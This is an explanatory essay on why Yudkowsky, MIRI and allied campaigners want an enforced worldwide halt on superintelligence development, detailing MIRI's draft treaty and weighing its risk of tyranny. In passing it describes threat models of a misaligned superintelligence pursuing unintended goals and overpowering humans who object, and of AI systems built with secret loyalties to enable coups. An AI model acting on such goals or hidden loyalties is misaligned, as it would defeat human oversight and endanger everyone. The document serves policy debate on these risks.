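# Why Yudkowsky, MIRI and other pause advocates accept strong international control over AI, and how they answer fears of tyranny

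## What do Yudkowsky and MIRI want governments to do, and why must it bind everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) everywhere on Earth, by treaty and, as a last resort, by force. ASI means AI that substantially outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies are trying to build it, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if any of them succeeds with present methods, everyone will die. A treaty strong enough to prevent that would give a few governments control over advanced computer chips, over some kinds of research, and over the use of force against states that refuse to comply. Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies still want the treaty, though they know critics fear that power on this scale would end in tyranny.

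Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 under another name, originally to build a superintelligence, according to *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's critical review of the pair's book. He soon came to think this was dangerous, and the institute turned to technical research on how to make a superintelligence safe. Soares joined in 2014 and is now its president. By April 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that humanity would not solve the safety problem. MIRI shifted its effort towards policy and public communication from mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by Barnett and Scher, two members of its policy staff.

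### Superintelligence, misalignment and chips

The fear starts with how companies make AI. Engineers set up billions of numbers, the model's weights, and spend months adjusting them with a fairly simple optimisation procedure, run over trillions of words, until they produce useful behaviour. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can tell what the system will do by looking at those numbers. An AI is misaligned if it has goals that its makers did not intend. It can have goals in this sense without an inner life, just as a chess engine defends its queen and lays traps as if it wanted to win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but produced humans who crave ice cream. They expect training to leave an ASI with goals at least as odd. Keeping people alive would probably not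 be the most efficient way to achieve those goals, and the ASI would outthink anyone who objected.

Training also takes a great deal of computing. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The work runs on specialised chips (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, and regulators can count mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one such chip. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on their book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments can control training through this hardware. In mid-2025 an H100 cost about $30,000 and drew as much power as an average American home. The largest data centres held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, used as much electricity as a small city, and were visible in satellite images. Even a data centre inside a mountain would be hard to hide, since by their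 estimate diesel generators for 200,000 chips would need about twenty tank trucks of fuel every day. The supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes a machine that the process requires.

Better algorithms could weaken controls on hardware, because each improvement lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. A dangerous training run might one day fit on far fewer chips, so Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the research as well as control the hardware. They guess that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skill to make such improvements, though they allow that the number could be much higher. They also concede that stopping gets harder every month, and that plans for a later start would restrict personal freedom more.

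### The TIME article and what Yudkowsky said afterwards

Yudkowsky put the demands most bluntly in an article that TIME published on 29 March 2023. An open letter released that day called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he had declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. He could imagine one exemption, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

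The passage on enforcement drew the most attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to say explicitly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

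Some critics took this as a call to use nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky rejected that reading in an addendum two days later. He meant that states should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear arms and threatened to retaliate. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He granted that most treaties bind only their signatories and that a threat to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

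He has spoken less carefully at other times. In an old interview, speaking off the cuff, he pictured a US–Chinese treaty that involved nuclear weapons. When a reader brought this up in the comments under a later essay, Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant it as a policy, and he recanted and apologised for the phrasing.

That essay, Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), followed a Molotov cocktail attack on the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It distinguishes force by states from violence by individuals. In a state that works well, lawful force comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying, whereas a lone attacker gives them no such assurance. He also argues that the attacker would achieve nothing, because if one executive or company disappeared, the researchers would move elsewhere, rivals would buy the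 chips, and humanity would die slightly later.

A commenter under the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but objected to equating "predictable" with "state", because states can also be capricious, especially when their rulers grant themselves exceptions. Yudkowsky's distinction is therefore reassuring about a treaty of this kind only if the body that enforces it follows its own rules, and he says himself that not all countries do.

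### What the book asks for

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) turned the article's demands into "Shut It Down", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places where observers from several treaty powers can monitor it. Because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, they would set the threshold low, at about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. It would be "illegal to have nine GPUs that powerful in your garage" without monitoring by the international authority.

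So the claim that they would outlaw a handful of unmonitored top-end chips is accurate. Collier reads the passage the same way and notes that the leading training runs of 2025 used tens of thousands of GPUs, thousands of times the limit. The pair defend the figure on their website, under the heading *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They admit that something would be lost, but argue that few hobbyists would notice because nine H100s cost at least $270,000. They also argue that a limit set too low would hamper some interesting projects, while one set too high would kill everyone.

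They do not want a permanent ban. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they write that humanity should build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but they reject a joint international laboratory that would start on it now. They point out that the operators at Chernobyl had put off their safety test three times before the attempt that destroyed the reactor, and expect that an AI consortium would also press ahead because another delay would be embarrassing.

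### Why one defector is enough

The case for binding everyone has four steps:

1. ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.
2. No builder, however well-meaning, knows how to control it.
3. A single project anywhere is therefore fatal to people everywhere.
4. A ban must therefore cover the whole world, and somebody must be able to enforce it.

Yudkowsky argues in the 2026 essay that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the ASI that kills people in every other country. He would let the market handle products that endanger only their willing customers, and local law handle those that harm bystanders, as cigarette smoke does. For a product that kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks a treaty is needed. The campaign group ControlAI similarly argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a domestic ban on building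 data centres would not stop ASI. It prefers a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country stops alone.

The ban would bind every state, including some that had never accepted it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that a plan that needed every country's signature would be impossible, and that a coalition of nuclear powers could impose the ban on a country that stayed out. States would not all have to stop at the same time. Barnett and Scher consider a version in which the United States halts first and uses its lead to negotiate, though they doubt that a domestic halt would last long once other countries caught up.

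The first step is the weakest. Many people who take the danger seriously do not conclude that "everyone dies". A sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong accepts the thesis with the word "probably" added. Kraus thinks three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds one. Unlike evolution, AI companies have engineers who can stop, run tests and change course. Weaker AI systems might help align stronger ones, and visible accidents might push governments to act earlier.

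Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that lessons from systems too weak to kill anyone may not hold for the first system that can. Collier objects that this assumes a sudden jump in capability, which their book hardly defends, and that people would get more than one try if progress were continuous. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument does not depend on a jump. Neither side can settle this by experiment, because such a system does not yet exist.

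How much the doubt weakens the case for a worldwide ban depends on what governments would do about it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat, because they would be racing towards their own deaths. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, makes the same appeal to national interest in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who expect defection are imagining a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. They admit that some state might take that bet, but they think the real odds are nothing like that.

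This reply assumes that ASI would almost certainly kill everyone, which is the premise in doubt. If the risk were 5 per cent, the rest of the world would still have good reason to want a ban, because it would share the danger and perhaps none of the benefits. But anyone hoping to build ASI would have a motive to cheat. So the less certain the catastrophe, the more a treaty must rely on inspectors and threats rather than consent. North Korea, which the pair cite as a reassuring example because it has never used its nuclear weapons, is an awkward one, because it built them in defiance of international law, and the pair hold that building ASI would itself be fatal.

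For leaders who remain unpersuaded, Yudkowsky and Soares fall back on deterrence. They argue that if the United States, China, Russia and other powers made clear that they would treat any ASI project as a threat to their lives, even a leader who doubted the danger would hesitate to test them. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But neither Iran nor Iraq, whose nuclear programme was struck in 1981, had nuclear weapons at the time, so the two strikes are poor evidence for what would happen if the target did. In *The end is nigh*, the Spectator's reviewer doubts that the great powers would trust one another enough for this to work, or that China would do nothing while the United States attacked North Korea.

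### An off switch before a halt

Barnett and Scher ask for less to begin with. They want governments to build an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to impose a halt, before anyone decides to use it. They define a halt as a worldwide, enforced moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. It would last until the field had justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. A legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, would hold the off switch. The switch might have settings for shorter or longer stops and for different kinds of AI activity.

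Yudkowsky and MIRI mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They argue that people who doubt the extinction risk can support this too, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous capabilities, and because being able to halt AI development doesn't commit anyone to doing so. This is a fair argument for having the option, but a government can only stop AI projects on demand if it already knows where the chips are and what they are doing. Sceptics who support the option would therefore get much of the surveillance even if a halt never came.

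The agenda gives the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and Barnett and Scher state that it does not speak for MIRI overall. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, where they advise against merely keeping the option of a halt open, because they think matters are already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda (2026) is closer to their view. It calls a global halt the only sufficient response, and the off switch the place to start if a halt is not yet politically feasible. After the agenda, the Technical Governance Team wrote rules for a halt itself in the example treaty it published in November 2025 (the draft agreement).

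Barnett and Scher acknowledge that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends. They expect careful design and enforcement by many states to reduce that risk, but their open research questions still include how to keep the switch from people seizing power illegitimately.

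## What powers would the draft agreement create, and who would hold them?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team set out the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. They describe many of their numbers as guesses that would need more study. They concede that governments could abuse some of the proposed powers, such as tracking researchers, but they think the current AI race is more likely to end in tyranny. They hope nearly every country will join, but would let two countries run the agreement.

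### An Executive Council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. According to MIRI's summary, the Council would act by unanimous consensus. It would set budgets and policy and appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, review training runs and classify research. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General could change the main limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

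Because the Council would act by consensus between the United States and China, neither could use it against a third country unless the other agreed. But the rule would give no protection against anything both of them wanted. The two could even amend the agreement, and an amendment would take effect for every party as soon as they agreed on it. Other governments could attend a review conference every three years and make recommendations, which the Council would be "not obligated to adopt".

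MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping it small. The two countries lead in AI, no agreement would work without them, and rules are quicker to change when fewer governments have to consent. They expect other powerful states may get seats, but leave that to negotiation.

### Training runs and chips

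Anyone could do a training run below 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to notify the technical body in advance, submit the code, and give the body's staff supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, though the technical body could grant exemptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

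When the team chose the upper limit, leading models had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Under these rules, a university in India would need written permission from two foreign governments to train a mid-sized model. An American company would need China's permission, and a Chinese company would need America's. Inspectors could not carry data away from the site, but the technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so both would learn a great deal about everyone else's AI work.

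Within 120 days after the agreement took effect, each country would also have to find every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The 16-H100 threshold is twice the limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The cluster limit fits the training limits. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. (The team gets the same rate by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, with the chips working at half their capacity.) The times are then:

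- 10²² FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

It would take the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster a week to reach the point where permission is required and two years to reach the outright ban. At the same rate, the owner would pass the 10²³ limit on modifying older models in about 73 days, and the authorities might never know unless somebody told them. The technical body could lower the limits as algorithms improve.

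Private owners would keep their chips but lose much of their control over them. A large data centre could stay where it is, under inspection, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely. Owners could not transfer chips without two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors or cameras would monitor the chips continuously, and if nobody could verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The permitted monitoring methods include a remote switch that would let the Council disable chips itself. Military and intelligence data centres might get lighter treatment, and Scher and colleagues admit that other countries could see this as unfair.

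The Council could also cap the annual production of AI chips, and both its members would have to agree before one party sold chipmaking equipment to another. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips. Sellers would need the technical body's authorisation to supply those countries with other modern processors, such as those in smartphones. The team regards access to chips as an incentive to join, though the restrictions would also threaten a country that depends on imported electronics.

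### Research and researchers

The draft agreement would restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training it outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making such chips. Applied work, for example on medical diagnosis or new materials, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities towards ASI. The technical body would class each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, meaning that officials monitor it. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. A division with a representative from every party would interpret the categories and could change them, subject to the Council's veto.

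The team cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that law, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this rule violates the constitutional right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works.

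Officials would need to watch people as well as machines. The United States and China could interview researchers who once did restricted work or now work in a related area, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The technical body could track where these people work. The United States and China could also place auditors inside organisations they considered high-risk, including former AI companies.

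The number of people affected depends on what counts as a neighbouring area. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Each country would set its own penalties, which would have to be proportionate but severe enough to deter. The commentary mentions the fines and prison terms in the 1946 act and suggests that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity.

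If the Council received credible information about a hidden project, it could order a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. But no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council changed the number, and each country could reject inspectors it did not trust.

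The agreement would protect whistleblowers who report violations of it or other activities that seriously risk human extinction. Governments could not let anyone dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, non-disclosure agreements would not bind them, and other countries in the agreement would offer asylum to them and their families. But to be protected, an official who revealed that a government was using its list of researchers to harass dissidents would have to show that this broke the agreement, and none of the rules on research plainly forbids it.

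### Force and withdrawal

Any party could take protective action (sabotage, seizure or military strikes) against another party or a country that never joined. It would need credible evidence that somebody was trying to build ASI in breach of the rules, or was about to, but it would not need the Council's prior permission. It would not always have to prove intent, because the draft agreement treats any unauthorised AI development above the training limits as an attempt to build ASI. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has described a "defensive military coalition" as a key frame for thinking about the agreement, and compares it with alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

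The draft agreement restricts this force in several ways:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate.
- Except in emergencies, sanctions and other peaceful measures must come first.
- The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, though it may delay this for security reasons.
- It may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, or for changing another country's government.
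- It may not annex territory or occupy it permanently.

These rules would make it harder to present a war of conquest as an AI safety measure. But they ban only permanent occupation, and they require attackers to protect civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions, and the Council reviews each action to decide whether it met them.

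A country could leave with twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Before leaving, it would have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place approved by the Council, or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards it would still face protective action if it tried to build ASI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties, but they want them because one departure could restart the race.

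Under the draft agreement, a smaller country could not vote on amendments, and it would lose its AI industry if it left. In many other treaties, a government that dislikes a new rule can refuse to ratify it or leave without losing much.

### Could anyone censure the United States or China?

Any party could accuse another of breaking the agreement or misusing a protective action. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to give an explanation. If the dispute continued, it would go to the Executive Council. If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. The dispute procedure includes no independent court.

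The United States and China could each block a finding against itself, because the Council acts by consensus. The articles on disputes and protective actions do not require an accused member to stand aside. If the United States bombed a data centre in Brazil on poor evidence, Brazil could complain and China could take Brazil's side, but the Council could not rule the strike disproportionate unless the United States agreed. Mistreating a whistleblower is a violation, but if China jailed an engineer for exposing a secret training run, the Council could not find that this had happened unless China agreed. The United States and China could each also veto a challenge inspection of its own sites.

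Brazil would have no such protection. If the United States and China both thought Brazil had broken the rules, they could order it to give up its chips.

While the Council has only two members, barring the accused member from the decision would leave the other to judge the case alone. Solving this problem would require a larger Council or an outside court.

The United States and China could still restrain each other. Each would verify the other's compliance through its own intelligence services, and neither would need a ruling before publishing evidence, imposing sanctions or taking protective action. The commentary also concedes that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, so a formal censure might not change a superpower's behaviour. But a country such as Brazil, which could not credibly threaten either power, has the most to gain from an impartial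 ruling. The draft agreement therefore gives other countries less protection from the United States and China than those two have from each other.

### How an earlier draft shared out power

The team first wrote a different version for the book's website, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In that version, a new International Superintelligence Agency would run the treaty, with a structure modelled on the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. The two drafts differ mainly in who governs, and they share most of the technical limits, including the training thresholds and the 16-H100 cluster limit.

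| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| How it decides | By majority on most matters | By consensus |
| Role of the other parties | A yearly conference with one vote each, which sets overall policy and elects Council members | Recommendations, and a review conference every three years |
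| Amendments | Every party must accept, or none may object within 90 days if the Council backs the change | The Council's consensus is enough |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, though it can ask for more time | US and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing |
| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with the United States and China |

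Under the earlier draft, the Council could have censured the United States or China. Each Council member had one vote and the permanent members had no veto, so eight of the fifteen votes would have been enough. A small state could also have blocked any amendment by itself.

But the earlier draft was harsher on researchers. It provided for monitoring their employment and "whereabouts". It restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make AI more capable or efficient. Its commentary offered the 1946 act as a template for severe penalties, and noted that the act allowed the death penalty for disclosures made with treasonous intent. The November draft takes away most of smaller states' say, but it also drops the word "whereabouts", narrows the restrictions to research that would materially advance towards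 ASI or undermine verification, and no longer mentions the death penalty.

The notes to the earlier draft suggest why the team changed course. In them, MIRI warned that a centralised agency needs more trust between governments, and that some might doubt its independence from its most powerful members. It mentioned a narrower arrangement between the United States and China as an alternative. The November draft takes up that idea and lets each country use its own spies and inspectors to check compliance. This probably makes the agreement easier for them to sign, since neither has to submit to a majority of other states, but it also removes the votes that might have restrained them.

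Neither text is meant to be final. MIRI called the first a starting point, written by people who are not policy experts and who had "possibly made some foolish mistakes". The basic structure had not changed by mid-2026. MIRI's summary in May described the same two-member Council. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference, and its abstract again described a coalition led by the United States and China.

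## Is a halt more likely to lead to tyranny than continued AI development?

MIRI's main answer to the fear of tyranny is that the race to ASI threatens freedom more than a halt does. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers. But they expect that without a halt, a private company would build the first ASI with little public oversight, perhaps with help from government agencies. If the ASI obeyed its makers, it could give them economic and military power that nobody could match, leaving control with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". The result could be authoritarian lock-in, a repressive order too stable to overturn. A halt would prevent anyone from gaining that power while governments worked out how to handle it.

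In their May 2025 agenda, Barnett and Scher compared ways of reaching a halt. One country might win the race and use its AI to shut down everyone else's projects, which would leave it ruling the rest of the world. They think the least authoritarian route is for many states to agree to a halt early, perhaps through a treaty with the same obligations for all. The draft agreement they helped write six months later fits that description poorly, because it would give the United States and China vetoes that no other country has.

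### MIRI's own ratings

The agenda sets out four possible futures. In the first, states build an off switch for AI development and eventually halt it. In the second, the American government races to build ASI through a national project and to gain control of AI development worldwide. In the third, companies carry on much as they do now, under light regulation. In the fourth, rival powers hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher rate each future on four dangers. Two of these are "misuse", meaning catastrophes that people cause with AI, such as attacks with biological weapons, and "bad lock-in", which includes a stable global dictatorship.

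| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt gets the same lock-in rating as light regulation and mutual sabotage, and only the national project is rated worse. So the table does not support the claim that a halt is safer for liberty than continuing as now. The halt rates better overall because of the other three columns.

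The prose makes stronger claims than the table. The agenda says the off switch carries "relatively little risk of authoritarian control", and the November paper says the default course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk", but neither gives a probability.

The two can be partly reconciled, because Barnett and Scher do not expect light regulation to last. They think that governments will intervene as AI becomes important to armies and economies, and that a national project is one likely result. The present course would then start at "Mid" and move towards "High". But that is a political forecast, and a halt could also get worse over time.

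### The argument needs an ASI that obeys someone

MIRI thinks nobody can control an ASI with present methods, in which case its makers could not use it to rule. Barnett and Scher write that a national project could bring American dominance if its ASI were "miraculously" aligned with its developers' intentions.

Suppose the race has a 5 per cent chance of producing a controlled ASI. Even if every controlled ASI led to dictatorship, the race would end in that kind of dictatorship at most 5 per cent of the time, and in most other cases everyone would be dead. So on MIRI's own forecast, a halt could easily carry more risk of tyranny than the race.

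The argument therefore persuades mainly readers who doubt MIRI's forecast. Someone who expects companies to solve alignment has less reason to fear extinction but more reason to fear whoever owns the aligned AI. Scher and colleagues themselves say that misalignment is their main reason for a halt, and they put AI-backed police states among the catastrophes that humanity could probably survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares make less use of the argument. Their website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the question "Aligned to whom?" thorny and answers that development must halt in any case. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page written with Yudkowsky, Soares also warns campaigners that arguments about issues they privately consider secondary are likely to look "off" to listeners.

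### Tyranny without superintelligence

Weaker AI could also help someone seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025) argues that automating armies and government agencies would remove this check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three routes to a coup. A leader could replace officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later relies on. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

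This supports MIRI's comparison better than the case of the obedient ASI does, because such a coup needs only AI that follows orders. But the evidence consists of scenarios, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. The research also counts against an off switch, and Barnett and Scher themselves cite it in their questions about the switch's security. The draft agreement would also leave existing models in use, so a government could keep using them to watch its citizens, and those models would be more capable the later a halt came.

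People could also lose their freedom without any dictator. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (2026), Mattila interviewed David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who runs the campaign group Evitable and co-wrote a paper on "gradual disempowerment". Krueger argues that companies and governments serve human interests partly because they need humans to run them. Once AI makes better decisions than humans, he says, those who hand over decisions fastest will have a competitive advantage, and shareholders might sue a company that kept human managers. AI will also decide how the people who grow rich this way spend their money. Krueger thinks companies could eventually thrive with AIs producing and consuming the goods after all humans have died.

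Mattila objected that people are very good at resisting new technology, even when it would help them, and that poor countries keep their sovereignty despite an overwhelming disadvantage. Krueger answered that those who resist the technology become easy targets for those who adopt it, and that many weak states are less sovereign than they look. The incentive he describes is real, but the size of its effect is a guess. It gives governments a good reason to coordinate on something, but a weaker reason to let two of them enforce a worldwide halt.

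### How much extra risk of tyranny is a halt worth?

Even if a halt did make tyranny more likely, it could still be the better choice. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Suppose a halt would cut that to 2 per cent, and suppose permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. The halt breaks even when:

extra tyranny risk = (10 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 16 percentage points

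"Extra" means on top of whatever risk of tyranny the race carries. If the race has a 5 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, the halt is worth having until its own chance reaches 21 per cent. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. In each row here, the halt removes four-fifths of the extinction risk:

| Extinction risk without and with a halt | Tyranny half as bad as extinction | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
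|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 18% | Any amount | 72 points | 36 points |
| 10% → 2% | 16 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 1% → 0.2% | 1.6 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

The figures are invented, but they help to explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would accept almost any political risk, unless tyranny is much worse than death. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent, the treaty would have to carry very little political risk to be worth signing. The halt also has to work. If a secret project meant that the halt cut extinction risk only from 10 to 8 per cent, the 16 points would shrink to 4.

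Real estimates are even further apart. In late 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* carried a debate between Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if AI had no regulator like the one for medicines. Ball said 0.01 per cent, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. At Ball's figure, a halt would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of tyranny by less than about one sixtieth of a percentage point.

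### Yudkowsky's own answer

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky responds to the claim that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. He doesn't think anyone is sure enough of this for humanity to "lie down and die instead". He cites the history of nuclear weapons as evidence. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb, but proliferation was much slower than the pessimists had forecast, and ordinary people never had to take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thinks an ASI ban would affect ordinary people just as little, since few people plan to spend billions on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre.

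The nuclear precedent shows that governments can slow a dangerous technology without becoming tyrannical. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons. The world has survived that, whereas Yudkowsky thinks one ASI anywhere would kill everyone. An ASI ban would therefore have to succeed completely, and nobody knows whether controls as mild as the nuclear ones could achieve that.

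He also makes the ban sound narrower than it is. Under the draft agreement, no one could keep more than sixteen H100s unmonitored, and sixteen cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Researchers would also face limits on what they may publish. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site estimates that a law against publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people, and that police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest.

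Yudkowsky is wary of state power and counts himself among "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians." He acknowledges that the treaty rests on force and says it would be beneath his dignity to pretend otherwise. In *Are you anti-technology?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he and Soares say they generally trust science and progress but make an exception for ASI because its developers would be gambling with the whole species.

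### Where other campaigners differ

Miotti wants a treaty too, but believes existing tools of statecraft would be enough. The United States would ban ASI at home, then build an agreement on the principle of "trust but verify", with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter outsiders. He does not propose airstrikes or discuss whether the enforcers might abuse their position.

Krueger worries more about surveillance. He sees three options: let people use AI as they like, "lock it down" by having governments watch what everyone does on every computer, or get rid of advanced AI. He thinks locking it down would concentrate power dangerously and probably fail. He would rather eliminate giant data centres, recent chips and the advanced techniques for making them, and leave consumer electronics alone.

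MIRI's draft stops well short of monitoring every computer, but it would keep the AI chips and have them inspected continuously. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips, and they accept that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. Krueger's plan would take more away from the public, but it looks safer against tyranny because there would be less to monitor and no government would keep a stock of AI chips that it could use against its own citizens.

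Anthony Aguirre, who also works at the Future of Life Institute, sees concentrated power as a central reason to stop. His chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep The Future Human, is about artificial general intelligence, which would come before ASI. He expects it to give a few unaccountable companies more power than nation states have, and to let governments watch each citizen individually. Safety features would not prevent this, because companies and governments would be using the AI in permitted ways. His argument avoids the weakness in MIRI's version, since the danger remains even if the AI follows instructions. Aguirre also thinks no institution could be trusted to develop such a system without inviting attack, which counts against a joint government project as much as a private one.

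Tegmark would do without a world authority. He wants AI companies to prove their products safe before release, as drug companies must. Nuclear reactor operators have to show that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years, and Tegmark thinks makers of very powerful AI should have to show that they can keep control of it. He expects China to restrain its own companies because the Communist Party would never let one build something that could overthrow it, and he expects the United States to do the same. His approach would centralise much less power than MIRI's plan, but it would leave the world exposed to any government that misjudged the danger.

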